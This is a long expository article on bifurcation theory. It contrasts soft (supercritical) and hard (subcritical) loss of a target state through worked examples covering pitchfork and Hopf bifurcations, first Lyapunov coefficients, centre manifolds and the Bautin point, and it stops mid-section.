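# Supercritical and subcritical bifurcations: soft and hard loss of a target state

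## Target states, attractors and what it means to lose one

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's resting states or repeating motions as an outside condition passes a critical value. Bifurcations matter most for systems that hold themselves near one particular state, because they mark the point where a system can no longer do this. At a supercritical bifurcation, a new stable state grows continuously out of the old one. At a subcritical bifurcation, no stable state remains nearby, so the system jumps to a distant one and may not come back when the old conditions return.

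A plastic ruler and a drinks can show the difference. An upright ruler pressed from above stays straight up to a certain load, then bows to one side. It bows further as the load increases and straightens when the load is removed. A can pressed the same way keeps its shape and then collapses. In the Harvard tests behind MRSEC's *Crushing soda cans*, cans buckled with a loud snap, and a can with a dent in its side was easier to crush. Thompson and Sieber (2015), in *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures*, explain the difference by the bent shapes available near the critical load. A column has a rising path of these shapes, so when the load increases slightly, the column can rest in a slightly more bent shape. For a thin shell the path falls and is unstable, and no slightly dented shape can carry the load at rest.

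The can also tends to fail early. Yang and Schneider (2026) point out in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* that nominally similar shells buckle at vastly different loads, often far below the theoretical one. In their computations, a shell with one dent half as deep as its wall is thick lost its unbuckled shape at 56% of the compression that a perfect shell would withstand, and its resisting force dropped abruptly.

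### The vocabulary on one equation

A stripped-down model of the ruler, which leaves out its inertia, is

dx/dt = μx − x³.

Here x is the sideways bend and μ is the load minus the critical load, in convenient units. The left-hand side is the rate at which the bend changes. The bend is the *state*, which the system's own dynamics change. The load is a *parameter*, a condition that someone sets from outside or that changes much more slowly than the state.

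An *equilibrium* is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, so dx/dt = 0. When μ is negative, the only equilibrium is x = 0, the straight ruler. Any bend shrinks. For example, at μ = −1 a bend of 0.5 changes at a rate of −0.625, back towards zero. The straight ruler is therefore an *attractor*, a state (or cycle, or larger set) to which nearby states return. Its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states that end there, is the whole line.

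When μ is positive, x = 0 is still an equilibrium, but a tiny bend now grows. Two new equilibria, both attractors, appear at x = √μ, where the ruler is bowed right, and x = −√μ, where it is bowed left. Every positive x is in the basin of the right-hand attractor and every negative x is in the basin of the left-hand one, with the straight ruler on the border between them. The change at μ = 0 is the bifurcation.

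The demonstration notes in the University of Manchester's *Structural concepts* describe the ruler as deflecting "suddenly". The bend feels abrupt because √μ rises vertically from zero, so a load 0.01 past critical already produces a bend of 0.1. It is still gradual in the sense that matters here, because a small enough excess load gives as small a bend as one likes.

Repeating motion needs a second variable. Let x stand for distance from a central point, and let the system also circle that point at a steady speed. For positive μ, the equilibrium at √μ becomes a circle of radius √μ, and trajectories from inside and outside spiral onto it. This circle is a *limit cycle*, an isolated repeating orbit. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle because its mechanism restores the same swing after a nudge. An ideal frictionless pendulum has none, because swings of every size repeat, so its orbits are not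 isolated and none attracts its neighbours.

### How fast disturbances die out

Whether an equilibrium is stable against small disturbances depends on λ, the slope of the equation's right-hand side at the equilibrium. When the distance u between the state and the equilibrium is small, its square and cube are far smaller and can be dropped, which leaves du/dt = λu. The solution is u(t) = u(0)e^(λt), so disturbances decay if λ is negative and grow if it is positive. For the straight ruler, λ = μ. At μ = −1, a small bend shrinks to 37% of its size in one unit of time, while at μ = −0.01 this takes a hundred units.

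With several state variables, the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes, replaces the single slope, and its *eigenvalues* replace λ. Eigenvalues can be complex. The real part gives the rate at which a disturbance grows or decays, and a non-zero imaginary part means that it also oscillates. An equilibrium is linearly stable if every real part is negative and unstable if any is positive.

These rates normally vary continuously with the parameter, so a negative rate can become positive only by passing through zero. A rate also reaches zero when an equilibrium vanishes by merging with an unstable neighbour, because one of the pair has a negative rate and the other a positive one, and the two must be equal at the merger. The slowest recovery rate is therefore zero at a *stability boundary*, the set of parameter values at which an equilibrium or cycle stops being stable.

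The rate is not enough to predict what happens beyond the boundary. Changing one sign in the ruler equation gives dx/dt = μx + x³. The slope at x = 0 is still μ, so the linear calculation gives the same answer for both equations at every load. But at μ = 0.01, the bend settles at 0.1 in the original equation, while in the altered one any nonzero bend grows without limit (in a real object, until something the equation omits stops it). The difference comes from the sign of the cubic term, which the linear approximation leaves out.

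Even when the target state is stable, the rate at which small disturbances decay does not show how large a disturbance it can recover from. At μ = −0.01, small disturbances decay equally fast in both equations, but the original recovers from disturbances of any size, while the altered one recovers only from those smaller than 0.1. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) states that linear stability is necessary for a basin of non-zero size, but that little more can be said about how the two are related. It presents a class of systems whose basin is largest exactly where linear stability is lost.

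### From attractor to target state

The idea of a *target state* comes from a different literature. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes a computer program solving an equation and a team of people building a house as examples of an *optimizing system*. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. If someone removes a few walls from the half-built house at night, the builders put them back. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

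Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. If something overwrites the guess while the program runs, the following steps correct the error. For very small steps, the program follows dx/dt = 4(2x − x³), which is the ruler equation at μ = 2 running four times as fast, and the target is the attractor at x = √2.

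The example also shows that basins are easy to overestimate. Flint includes every number that the computer can store in the basin of √2, but a negative guess leads to −√2, and a guess of exactly zero stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. With the step size in Flint's code, a guess of 100 produces a next guess of about −3,900, and the guesses then diverge. Flint calls the edge of the basin its rim and says that a system pushed beyond it "dies".

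Flint equates the target configuration set with what mathematicians call an attractor, and the translation mostly works. One of his examples does not, because he describes a satellite's orbit as a limit cycle, but by his own account the satellite has no tendency to return to it. In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy found the clause about disturbances redundant, since a system that stays inside the basin after a disturbance still heads for the attractor.

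A target can be wider than any single attractor. A growing tree that loses a branch still becomes a full-grown tree, though with a different shape, and Flint counts all such shapes as one target set. Whether a system has lost its target then depends on where the observer draws the edge of the set. If the target is for the ruler to stay within 0.1 of straight, the ruler still meets it past the bifurcation, until μ reaches 0.01.

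Many attractors are also not goals in any interesting sense. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a group working on the theory of agents, accepts that attractors represent optimizers and says the interesting ones are the narrower class called agents. It adds that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Kosoy objected that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and a rolling ball cannot. Without that condition, she argued, pandemics and runaway warming count as optimization risks alongside AI. This is a good objection to using the definition to say what an agent is. It matters less for the question of how a target is lost, because a ball and an agent can both leave a basin.

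The definition also leaves open how small the target must be relative to its basin. Flint excludes a capped bottle of water because its target, the water staying inside, is as large as its basin. He calls the universe drifting towards disorder at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all possible states are disordered. He sets no threshold between these cases and the square-root program. A threshold would be hard to set because the target's relative size depends on how one describes the system. For example, adding a thousand irrelevant variables that always reset to zero makes the basin larger but leaves the target the same size.

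The last mismatch concerns parameters. Flint requires physically closed systems, with the builders, their tools and their food all inside the chamber. A closed system has no outside conditions, so nothing can serve as μ, and a target can be lost only by crossing the rim. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, instead separate a small subsystem from a larger one and treat the influence of everything else as a parameter that varies with time. They note that real systems are only approximately closed. Bifurcations become visible only after such a separation, and the modeller chooses where to make it.

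### Three ways to lose a target

With state and parameter separated, "losing the target" turns out to cover three different events.

The attractor may stop being stable but remain an equilibrium. Above its critical load, for example, a perfectly straight ruler could in principle stay straight, but the slightest bend grows.

The attractor may also disappear. The simplest case is dx/dt = x² − μ. For positive μ it has a stable equilibrium at −√μ and an unstable one at √μ. The two meet as μ falls to zero. Below zero there is no equilibrium, and x increases from every starting point. This is a *fold* (or saddle-node) bifurcation, and the dented shell that Yang and Schneider computed gives way at a fold. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) groups disappearance with loss of stability as "bifurcation-induced tipping", since in either case a parameter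 has crossed a critical level.

In the third event, the attractor still exists and is stable, but a disturbance carries the state out of its basin. A shell loaded below its critical value can buckle this way. Thompson and Sieber call it metastable: stable against small disturbances and unstable against larger ones. The energy needed to make it buckle falls as the load rises and reaches zero at the buckling load. They propose measuring this energy without breaking the shell, by pushing a rigidly controlled probe into its side and recording the resisting force until it drops to zero. The area under the force-displacement curve is the energy barrier. Simulation can take the probe's place for systems that can't be physically probed. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of climate tipping, starts many runs from random states and counts the fraction that end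 at a given attractor.

Random noise can add up to the same effect as a single disturbance, and so can a parameter that changes too fast. Ashwin and colleagues make the two equilibria of the fold equation drift along the line at a steady speed r. A state that starts at the stable equilibrium follows it with some lag as long as r is below μ. Above that speed, the state falls behind, crosses the unstable equilibrium and escapes, even though the attractor exists and is stable throughout. The same happens in the ecosystem model that O'Keeffe and Wieczorek study, where herbivores thrive if the growth rate of their food supply rises gradually but die out if the same rise happens too quickly.

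The three events need different remedies. If a disturbance knocks the state out of an intact basin, the parameter may be unchanged, and the remedy is to push the state back. After a bifurcation, pushing the state back achieves nothing until the parameter has returned too.

The ruler and the can undergo different kinds of bifurcation, which two working definitions distinguish. *Soft loss* is a loss of stability after which the system stays close to its old state for small overshoots of the stability boundary. *Hard loss* is a loss of stability after which the system leaves the neighbourhood of its old state, however small the overshoot. A knock that pushes the system out of an intact basin is neither, because the parameter has not crossed the stability boundary. In practice, such knocks and hard loss can be linked. If the basin shrinks as the parameter approaches a hard boundary, ever smaller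 knocks can push the system out, so a loaded can may well buckle before it reaches its critical load.

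## Supercritical and subcritical bifurcations, and how to tell them apart by calculation

The simplest equation that shows both soft and hard loss is the *pitchfork*,

dx/dt = μx + sx³,

where s is −1 for the ruler and +1 for the altered version. The linear part is the same in both, so both lose stability at μ = 0.

The two versions differ in their other equilibria. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by x gives μ + sx² = 0.

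With s = −1 the solutions are the bowed states x = ±√μ. The slope of the right-hand side there is μ − 3x² = −2μ, which is negative, so both states are stable and the bifurcation is supercritical. Each new resting state is a distance √μ from the original one, so an overshoot four times as large moves the system twice as far.

In the subcritical case, s = +1, the solutions are x = ±√(−μ), which exist only when μ is negative, while the target state is still stable. The slope is again −2μ, but this is now positive, so both equilibria are unstable. They mark the edges of the target state's basin of attraction: a state between them returns to zero, and a state outside them diverges. The basin is 2 units wide at μ = −1, 0.2 at μ = −0.01 and 0.02 at μ = −0.0001. At μ = 0 the edges meet at the target state and the basin disappears.

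The two cases already differ at μ = 0, where the linear term vanishes and leaves dx/dt = sx³. With s = −1, a disturbance of 0.1 still dies out, but slowly, taking 150 units of time to halve and another 600 to halve again. With s = +1, the same disturbance grows to infinity within 50 units.

### Why the cubic term decides

A general equation would also have an x² term, which would outweigh the cubic term near zero. Crawford's *Introduction to bifurcation theory* explains the absence of the x² term by a reflection symmetry, in which replacing x with −x only reverses the sign of the right-hand side. A ruler that can bow equally well to either side has this symmetry, which rules out every even power of x.

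For a symmetric system with one variable, the calculation consists of finding the parameter value at which the slope at zero vanishes and checking the sign of the x³ term there. In dx/dt = −x + k tanh x, for example, the slope at zero is k − 1, so the boundary is at k = 1. Since tanh x = x − x³/3 + …, the cubic coefficient at the boundary is −1/3 and the loss is soft. If sinh replaces tanh, the coefficient becomes +1/6 and the loss is hard.

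Real objects are never perfectly symmetric. A small constant h added to the right-hand side can represent this asymmetry, such as a slight initial bend in a ruler. In the soft case, the system then no longer passes through a bifurcation. Its state moves slightly away from zero at first and then curves smoothly into one of the branches, passing x = 0.1 at μ = 0 if h = 0.001.

In the hard case, the constant h moves the boundary to μ = −3(h/2)^(2/3), where the stable state, now slightly off centre, meets the nearer unstable one and disappears in a fold. The boundary is at μ = −0.019 for h = 0.001 and at μ = −0.088 for h = 0.01. Because of the two-thirds power, even a very small defect noticeably reduces the margin. This is a simplified model of how a dent makes a drinks can buckle under a smaller load.

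Crawford also points out that a perturbed pitchfork can show *hysteresis*, where the system switches at one parameter value on the way up and at another on the way back. Adding εx² to the soft equation produces this effect. A state nudged to the positive side at μ = 0 jumps to x = ε and returns only when μ has fallen to −ε²/4. With ε = 0.02, the jump is 0.02 and the return is at μ = −0.0001, so most measurements would record a soft loss.

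### The jump and the way back

The subcritical pitchfork sends the state to infinity, which no real system does. Some further term stops the growth. A common choice is −x⁵, as Knill has it in *Bifurcations*:

dx/dt = μx + x³ − x⁵.

Apart from x = 0, the equilibria now satisfy μ + x² − x⁴ = 0, which is a quadratic equation in x². Its solutions are

x² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2.

When μ is below −1/4, the square root is not real, so x = 0 is the only equilibrium. When μ is between −1/4 and 0, both signs give a positive x², and when μ is above 0, only the plus sign does. The slope at these nonzero equilibria is 2x²(1 − 2x²), so they are stable when x² is above 1/2 and unstable when it is below 1/2.

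| μ | Stable equilibria | Unstable equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | none |
| −0.20 | 0, ±0.851 | ±0.526 |
| −0.10 | 0, ±0.942 | ±0.336 |
| −0.01 | 0, ±0.995 | ±0.101 |
| +0.10 | ±1.045 | 0 |

Suppose the system starts at x = 0 with μ = −0.3, and μ rises slowly. Two distant stable states appear at μ = −1/4, but the system stays at x = 0 until μ passes 0. Even a tiny disturbance then carries it to |x| = 1, because no stable equilibrium is closer.

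Lowering μ back to −0.01 does not return the state to zero. It moves from 1 to 0.995 and stays there. At μ = −0.1 it is at 0.942, and at μ = −0.2 it is at 0.851. At μ = −1/4, where |x| has fallen to 0.707, the far state merges with the neighbouring unstable state in a fold and disappears, and the system drops to zero. The loop has two jumps, one of size 1 at μ = 0 and one of size 0.707 at μ = −1/4.

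Between these two values, the parameter alone does not determine the state. At μ = −0.1, one copy of the system may rest at zero and another at 0.942, depending only on their histories. The second copy can be brought back to zero without lowering μ to −1/4, by holding μ at −0.1 and pushing the state to within 0.336 of zero, from where it returns to zero by itself.

The local analysis captures only part of this behaviour. The cubic term produces the unstable equilibria near zero, and the estimate ±√(−μ) for their positions is accurate close to the boundary, giving a magnitude of 0.100 against a true 0.101 at μ = −0.01. At μ = −0.2 it gives 0.447 against 0.526. The far state exists only because of the x⁵ term. If this term is −cx⁵, the state jumps to a magnitude of 1/√c at μ = 0 and returns at μ = −1/(4c). With c = 0.01, it jumps to 10 and returns only at μ = −25. Up to the cubic term, the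 equation is the same for every c, so a positive cubic coefficient shows that the state will leave zero, but not how far it will go or how far μ must fall to bring it back.

A hard loss also looks much like a soft one at first. At μ = 0.01, a disturbance of 0.001 takes about 406 units of time to reach 0.05 in the soft equation and about 380 in the hard one. The soft version then levels off at 0.1, while the hard version passes 0.5 about 80 units after reaching 0.05.

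### Losing the target by oscillating

The pitchfork depends on symmetry, which many systems lack. Kuznetsov shows in *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory* that without such special structure, changing a single parameter can generally destabilize an equilibrium in only two ways. If a real eigenvalue reaches zero, the usual result is a fold, where the stable state disappears and leaves no equilibrium nearby. If a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis, the result is a *Hopf bifurcation*, where the equilibrium survives but the system starts to oscillate around it. Of these two typical cases, only the Hopf bifurcation can be either supercritical or subcritical, so it needs the calculation.

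Near the boundary, the oscillation has an amplitude r and an angle θ. After a suitable change of coordinates, they follow

dr/dt = αr + ℓ₁r³, dθ/dt = ω,

up to terms that are negligible for small r. Here α is the real part of the critical eigenvalues, which passes through zero at the boundary, and ω is the speed of rotation. The number ℓ₁ is the *first Lyapunov coefficient*. The amplitude equation is the pitchfork again, with r in place of x and no negative values. What was an equilibrium at a non-zero x is now a limit cycle of radius √(−α/ℓ₁).

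If ℓ₁ is negative, the cycle exists for positive α and is stable. The system leaves its resting state but oscillates close to it, with an amplitude that shrinks to zero as α falls to zero. If ℓ₁ is positive, the cycle exists for negative α and is unstable. It forms the boundary of the stable equilibrium's basin of attraction and shrinks onto the equilibrium as α rises to zero. Adding a −r⁵ term produces a hysteresis loop like the one in the previous example, and for α between −1/4 and 0 the system can either rest or oscillate with large amplitude.

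Kuznetsov points out that restoring the parameter brings the system back to its equilibrium after a soft loss, but may not after a hard loss, because the state may have left the region from which it can return. He also notes that the stability of the equilibrium exactly at the critical value determines whether the loss is soft or hard, as it did for the pitchfork.

The theorem behind this requires the real part α to cross zero at a non-zero rate as the parameter changes, and ℓ₁ to be non-zero (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Hopf bifurcation*). The second condition matters because a change of stability does not by itself produce an isolated cycle. MIT's *Hopf Bifurcations* gives the pendulum with friction μ as a counterexample. Its resting state is stable for positive friction and unstable for negative friction, but its periodic swings all occur at μ = 0. When ℓ₁ is zero, as at a Bautin point,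 higher-order terms determine the outcome.

Kuznetsov warns that a soft loss can look like a jump in a recording. The soft picture assumes that the parameter stays fixed while the system settles. Suppose instead that α drifts slowly upwards from −0.5. The disturbance shrinks while α is negative and then grows, but in the linear approximation it regains its original size only when α reaches +0.5. By then the stable cycle (for ℓ₁ = −1) has a radius of about 0.71, and the system moves to it abruptly. Noise shortens this delay, but the change can still look like a jump. Slowly reversing the drift distinguishes the two cases, since a soft oscillation shrinks to nothing as α returns to zero, while a hard one persists after α turns negative.

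### Calculating the coefficient

For two variables there is an explicit formula. It requires coordinates in which the system at the boundary has the form

dx/dt = −ωy + f(x, y), dy/dt = ωx + g(x, y),

where f and g contain only quadratic and higher terms. Subscripts denote partial derivatives at the equilibrium, so that g_xy, for example, is the derivative of g once with respect to x and once with respect to y. The coefficient in the amplitude equation is then

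ℓ₁ = (1/16)[f_xxx + f_xyy + g_xxy + g_yyy] + (1/16ω)[f_xy(f_xx + f_yy) − g_xy(g_xx + g_yy) − f_xx g_xx + f_yy g_yy].

This version comes from Guckenheimer and Holmes's 1983 textbook, as quoted in *Hopf Bifurcations*, a summary from Montana State University. The first bracket contains third derivatives and the second contains only products of second derivatives, so quadratic terms can matter as much as cubic ones.

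A simple oscillator shows how the formula works:

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + μy + ay³.

Here ω = 1, f is zero, and g is ay³ at the boundary μ = 0. The only non-zero derivative is g_yyy = 6a, so ℓ₁ = 6a/16 = 3a/8. One can check this directly. On a circle of radius r, with y = r sin θ, the terms μy and ay³ change the radius at the rate μr sin²θ + ar³ sin⁴θ. Over a full turn, sin²θ averages 1/2 and sin⁴θ averages 3/8, which gives

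dr/dt = (μ/2)r + (3a/8)r³.

With a = −0.1, the coefficient is −0.0375, so the loss is soft. The system circles at a radius of √(−4μ/3a), which is about 0.37 at μ = 0.01. A coefficient closer to zero makes the circle larger. With a = −0.001, the loss is still soft, but the radius at the same μ is ten times as large.

Now let the second equation include two quadratic terms:

dy/dt = x + μy + pxy + qy² + ay³.

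The new derivatives are g_xy = p and g_yy = 2q, and the formula gives 16ℓ₁ = 6a − 2pq. With a = −0.1, p = 1 and q = −1, this is −0.6 + 2 = 1.4, so ℓ₁ = 0.0875. The loss is now hard, although the cubic term and the linear part are unchanged. At μ = −0.01, the system without the quadratic terms recovers from a disturbance of any size. With them, an unstable cycle of radius about 0.24 surrounds the target state, and the system does not return from a disturbance that takes it outside the cycle.

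This effect is easy to miss because the quadratic terms cancel at first. As MIT's notes explain, the square of a sine wave is a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency, and neither drives the original oscillation. The quadratic terms affect the oscillation only indirectly, by distorting the orbit and then acting on the distorted orbit.

In the example, qy² has the same sign whether y is positive or negative, so it shifts the average of x over a turn from zero to about −qr²/2. With x at that average, pxy acts like an extra linear term, −(pqr²/2)y. For p = 1 and q = −1 this is +(r²/2)y, which has the same effect as raising μ, and the effect grows with amplitude. The shift contributes −pq/4 to ℓ₁. The quadratic terms also distort the circular orbit, which contributes +pq/8 and cancels half of the first effect. The sum is −pq/8, as in the formula, so the quadratic terms contribute nothing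 if either p or q is zero.

Kuznetsov's textbook reaches the coefficient by a different route, which makes it a useful check. He combines the two variables into one complex number, z = x + iy, and expands the equation for z in powers of z and its conjugate z̄. Only three coefficients of the expansion matter: g₂₀, g₁₁ and g₂₁, which belong to the terms z²/2, zz̄ and z²z̄/2. His formula is

ℓ₁ = (1/2ω²) Re(i g₂₀g₁₁ + ωg₂₁),

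where Re means the real part. For the example, substituting x = (z + z̄)/2 and y = (z − z̄)/2i gives g₂₀ = (p − iq)/2, g₁₁ = iq/2 and g₂₁ = 3a/4. The result is (3a − pq)/8, which equals (6a − 2pq)/16.

The formula can also answer the question for a whole family of systems at once. Kuznetsov applies it to a model of predators and prey in which predators die at rate d and eat at a rate c·x/(α + x) when there are x prey. Here α is the number of prey at which predators eat at half their maximum rate, not the growth rate above. The two populations can coexist at a steady level if α is above (c − d)/(c + d), and they begin to cycle when it drops below that value. The first Lyapunov coefficient is negative for every permitted choice of the other constants, so the loss of the steady level is always soft.

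### Many variables

Most systems of interest have far more than two variables. The calculation remains possible because, at a typical boundary, only one or two directions are critical. In all the others disturbances still die out at a definite rate. The tempting shortcut is to set the other variables to zero and study the critical ones alone, but this can give the wrong answer. Kuznetsov's example is

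dx/dt = xy + x³, dy/dt = −y − 2x².

Here x is the critical variable and y decays. Setting y = 0 leaves dx/dt = x³, which suggests that the equilibrium is unstable. But y does not decay to zero. The term −2x² keeps pushing it, and it settles close to y = −2x². Substituting this value gives

dx/dt = −2x³ + x³ = −x³,

so the equilibrium is in fact stable. Although y is much smaller than x, the product xy is as large as the cubic term that decides the question. If one adds μx to the first equation, the example becomes a pitchfork with equilibria at exactly x = ±√μ. The shortcut would classify it as hard, and it is soft.

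The curve that y settles onto is a *centre manifold*. In general, a centre manifold is a curve or surface that passes through the equilibrium, tangent to the critical directions, and bends away from them further out. Trajectories that start on it stay on it, at least near the equilibrium. It has one dimension when a single real eigenvalue is critical and two at a Hopf bifurcation, however many variables the full system has. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, the full system near the boundary is equivalent to the two-variable Hopf equations plus separate directions in which disturbances decay or grow. If they decay in all of these directions, the bifurcation is of the same type in the full system as on the surface.

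Crawford explains that any equilibrium or cycle that remains close to the original equilibrium must lie on the centre manifold, so a search for new stable states nearby can ignore the rest of the state space. He also notes that the theorem guarantees a neighbourhood where this holds but does not give its size. The neighbourhood may be small if another direction decays only slightly faster than the critical one.

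It is not necessary to construct the surface explicitly. Kuznetsov derives a formula that uses the original variables:

ℓ₁ = (1/2ω) Re[⟨w, C(v, v, v̄)⟩ − 2⟨w, B(v, A⁻¹B(v, v̄))⟩ + ⟨w, B(v̄, (2iωI − A)⁻¹B(v, v))⟩].

A is the Jacobian at the boundary, and I is the identity matrix. The complex vector v is the eigenvector of A for the eigenvalue iω and describes the shape of the oscillation. The vector w is the eigenvector of the transpose of A for the eigenvalue −iω, scaled so that ⟨w, v⟩ = 1. The angle brackets denote the scalar product, with the complex conjugate of the first vector. B and C are the second and third derivatives of the right-hand side, applied to the vectors in parentheses.

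The three terms match the three effects in the worked example. The term with C is the direct effect of the cubic terms, 3a/8. The term with A⁻¹ is the shift of the orbit's centre, −pq/4. The term with 2iω is the distortion at twice the frequency, +pq/8. With the numbers used above, they are −0.0375, +0.25 and −0.125, which again sum to 0.0875.

The calculation stays manageable as the number of variables grows. A system with a thousand variables has about 10¹² third derivatives, counting repeats, but the formula uses only those along the plane of the oscillation. It also requires two critical eigenvectors and the solution of two sets of linear equations.

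Kuznetsov tests the formula on a three-variable feedback controller, y‴ + αy″ + βy′ + y(1 − y) = 0, where primes denote time derivatives. The only nonlinear term is y². The resting state y = 0 starts to oscillate when α falls below 1/β. The coefficient is negative for every positive β, so the loss of stability is always soft. He also derives formulas for systems that move in discrete steps, such as gradient descent, which the square-root program uses to step downhill.

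### Names and signs

A bifurcation is called subcritical when its unstable branch lies at parameter values below the critical one, where the target state is still stable. The bifurcation itself happens at the critical value and leads to a hard loss of the target state. The term is used differently in nuclear engineering, where a subcritical reactor is below the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the reaction dies out.

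Even this reading depends on the direction in which the parameter changes, so Kuznetsov calls the terminology somewhat misleading. In the predator-prey model, the stable cycle appears when α falls *below* its critical value, but the bifurcation is still supercritical. It is safer to check whether the branch that meets the target state is stable. Crawford reports no consensus on how to define the two words in general, though all the conventions agree for the Hopf bifurcation.

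The sign convention for the coefficient also varies between authors. A negative coefficient means a soft loss in Kuznetsov and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, but MIT's notes use Im(d), which is positive for a soft loss. This is because the equation in the notes is x″ + h = 0, with all the forces on the left-hand side, so a term that damps the motion has a plus sign. The magnitudes are not comparable either. Kuznetsov's coefficient is the one in the amplitude equation divided by ω, and its size depends on the length chosen for the eigenvector, so only its sign is meaningful.

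The direction of rotation can cause an outright error. Kuznetsov (2010), in *Bifurcation Phenomena*, works through the system

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x + αy + x² + xy + y²,

which turns clockwise, whereas the two-variable formula assumes anticlockwise rotation when ω is positive. Entering the derivatives with ω = 1 gives −1/4, which would mean a soft loss. The correct entry is ω = −1, which gives +1/4. Kuznetsov gets the same value by running time backwards, finding −1/4 for the reversed system and changing the sign. The loss is hard.

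A quick way to check the sign convention of an unfamiliar formula is to try it on dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + μy − y³. The term −y³ always opposes y, so the bifurcation must be soft, and the sign the formula gives here is the one it uses for soft bifurcations.

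## The Bautin point, and turning a hard boundary into a soft one

The first Lyapunov coefficient usually depends on other parameters besides the one that destabilizes the system. In the previous section's oscillator with quadratic terms, setting a = −0.1 and q = −1 makes the coefficient (2p − 0.6)/16, which is negative at p = 0.29 and positive at p = 0.31. The stability boundary is at μ = 0 for every p, so a small increase in p can turn a soft boundary into a hard one without moving it. The switch happens at a *Bautin point*, here μ = 0 and p = 0.3, which many authors call a generalized Hopf bifurcation.

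### A map with two parameters

When the cubic coefficient is close to zero, the next term in the amplitude equation matters too. In suitable units, the standard form that Kuznetsov derives is

dr/dt = b₁r + b₂r³ − r⁵.

Here b₁ is the growth rate of small oscillations, and b₂ has the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient. The hysteresis example in the previous section was the case b₂ = 1, with x in place of r.

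A cycle of radius r exists where b₁ + b₂r² − r⁴ = 0, which gives

r² = (b₂ ± √(b₂² + 4b₁))/2.

The slope of the right-hand side at such a radius is 2r²(b₂ − 2r²). A cycle is therefore stable if r² is above b₂/2 and unstable if it is below.

When b₂ is negative, only the plus sign can give a positive r², and only if b₁ is positive. The corresponding cycle is stable, and its radius shrinks to zero as b₁ falls to zero, so the half of the boundary with negative b₂ is soft.

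For positive b₂, the plus sign gives r² = b₂ at b₁ = 0. The stable cycle therefore already has radius √b₂ when the resting state loses stability, and the system jumps to it, so this half of the boundary is hard. The minus sign gives an unstable cycle for b₁ between −b₂²/4 and 0, which shrinks to the resting state as b₁ rises to 0. At b₁ = −b₂²/4 the two cycles merge at radius √(b₂/2), and for lower b₁ neither exists.

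A map with b₁ on the horizontal axis and b₂ on the vertical axis has three regions. To the right of the vertical axis, the resting state is unstable and a single stable cycle surrounds it. In the upper left, a wedge between the vertical axis and the curve b₁ = −b₂²/4 narrows to nothing at the Bautin point. Inside the wedge, the system can either rest or oscillate, and an unstable cycle separates the two basins. In the rest of the left half, the system always comes to rest.

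The map also shows how to undo a hard loss without a second jump. Suppose the system is oscillating at b₁ = −0.1 and b₂ = 1, with a radius of 0.94. Raising b₁ to 0.1 increases the radius to 1.04, and lowering b₂ to −1 then reduces it to 0.30. As b₁ falls back to −0.1, the radius shrinks smoothly to zero. Returning b₂ to 1 then restores the original conditions, with the system at rest. Lowering b₁ alone would end with the sudden drop described in the previous section.

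An oscillator with unusual friction gives the two parameters a physical meaning:

x″ + x = ε(a + bx² − x⁴)x′.

When the bracket is positive, the friction is negative and feeds the motion. For small ε, averaging over one oscillation gives dr/dt = ε(ar/2 + br³/8 − r⁵/16). The threshold is a = 0 for every b. If b is negative, the friction opposes the motion more strongly at larger displacements and the loss is soft. If b is positive, moderate displacements receive an extra push, and at the threshold the system jumps to a radius of √(2b). In *Bautin Bifurcation of a Modified Generalized Van der Pol-Mathieu Equation*, Kadeřábek (2016) studies a driven relative of this oscillator, from a family of equations that describe dusty plasmas. He proves that if the driving is weak enough, it has a Bautin point where the terms corresponding to a and b both vanish.

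A Bautin point must also lie wherever soft and hard stretches of one continuous Hopf boundary meet, because the coefficient has to pass through zero between them. This makes such points easier to find. Chen, Moiola and Wang (2000), in *Bifurcation Control*, describe a model of an electric power network with a subcritical Hopf bifurcation at a reactive power demand of 10.946 and a supercritical one at 11.407. They report that varying the generator's damping connects the two through a degenerate Hopf bifurcation.

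### Degrees of hardness

The height of the jump, √b₂, and the width of the hysteresis window, b₂²/4, measure how hard a boundary is. The table also gives the radius of the oscillation slightly past the boundary.

| b₂ | Jump at b₁ = 0 | Width of window | Radius at b₁ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

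The window shrinks much faster than the jump. Reducing b₂ from 1 to 0.2 roughly halves the jump but makes the window 25 times narrower. At b₂ = 0.05 the jump is still 0.22, while the window is only 0.0006 wide. An experimenter may therefore see a clear jump but find no measurable hysteresis.

The last column changes gradually from soft to hard. At b₂ = 0 the radius is the fourth root of b₁, so an overshoot of 0.0001 produces an oscillation of radius 0.1. The loss is still soft by definition, but someone who can control b₁ only to within 0.01 would hardly notice the difference between b₂ = 0 and b₂ = 0.05.

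Golubitsky and Langford (1981) point out in *Classification and Unfoldings of Degenerate Hopf Bifurcations* that the standard theorem remains true close to a degenerate point, but only in a neighbourhood so small that its conclusions are useless in practice. For example, when b₂ = −0.01 and b₁ = 0.01, the usual formula for the radius, √(−b₁/b₂), gives 1, but the actual radius is 0.31. The formula is accurate only when b₁ is much smaller than b₂², which is 0.0001 here.

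### The second Lyapunov coefficient

In the original units, the amplitude equation near a Bautin point is

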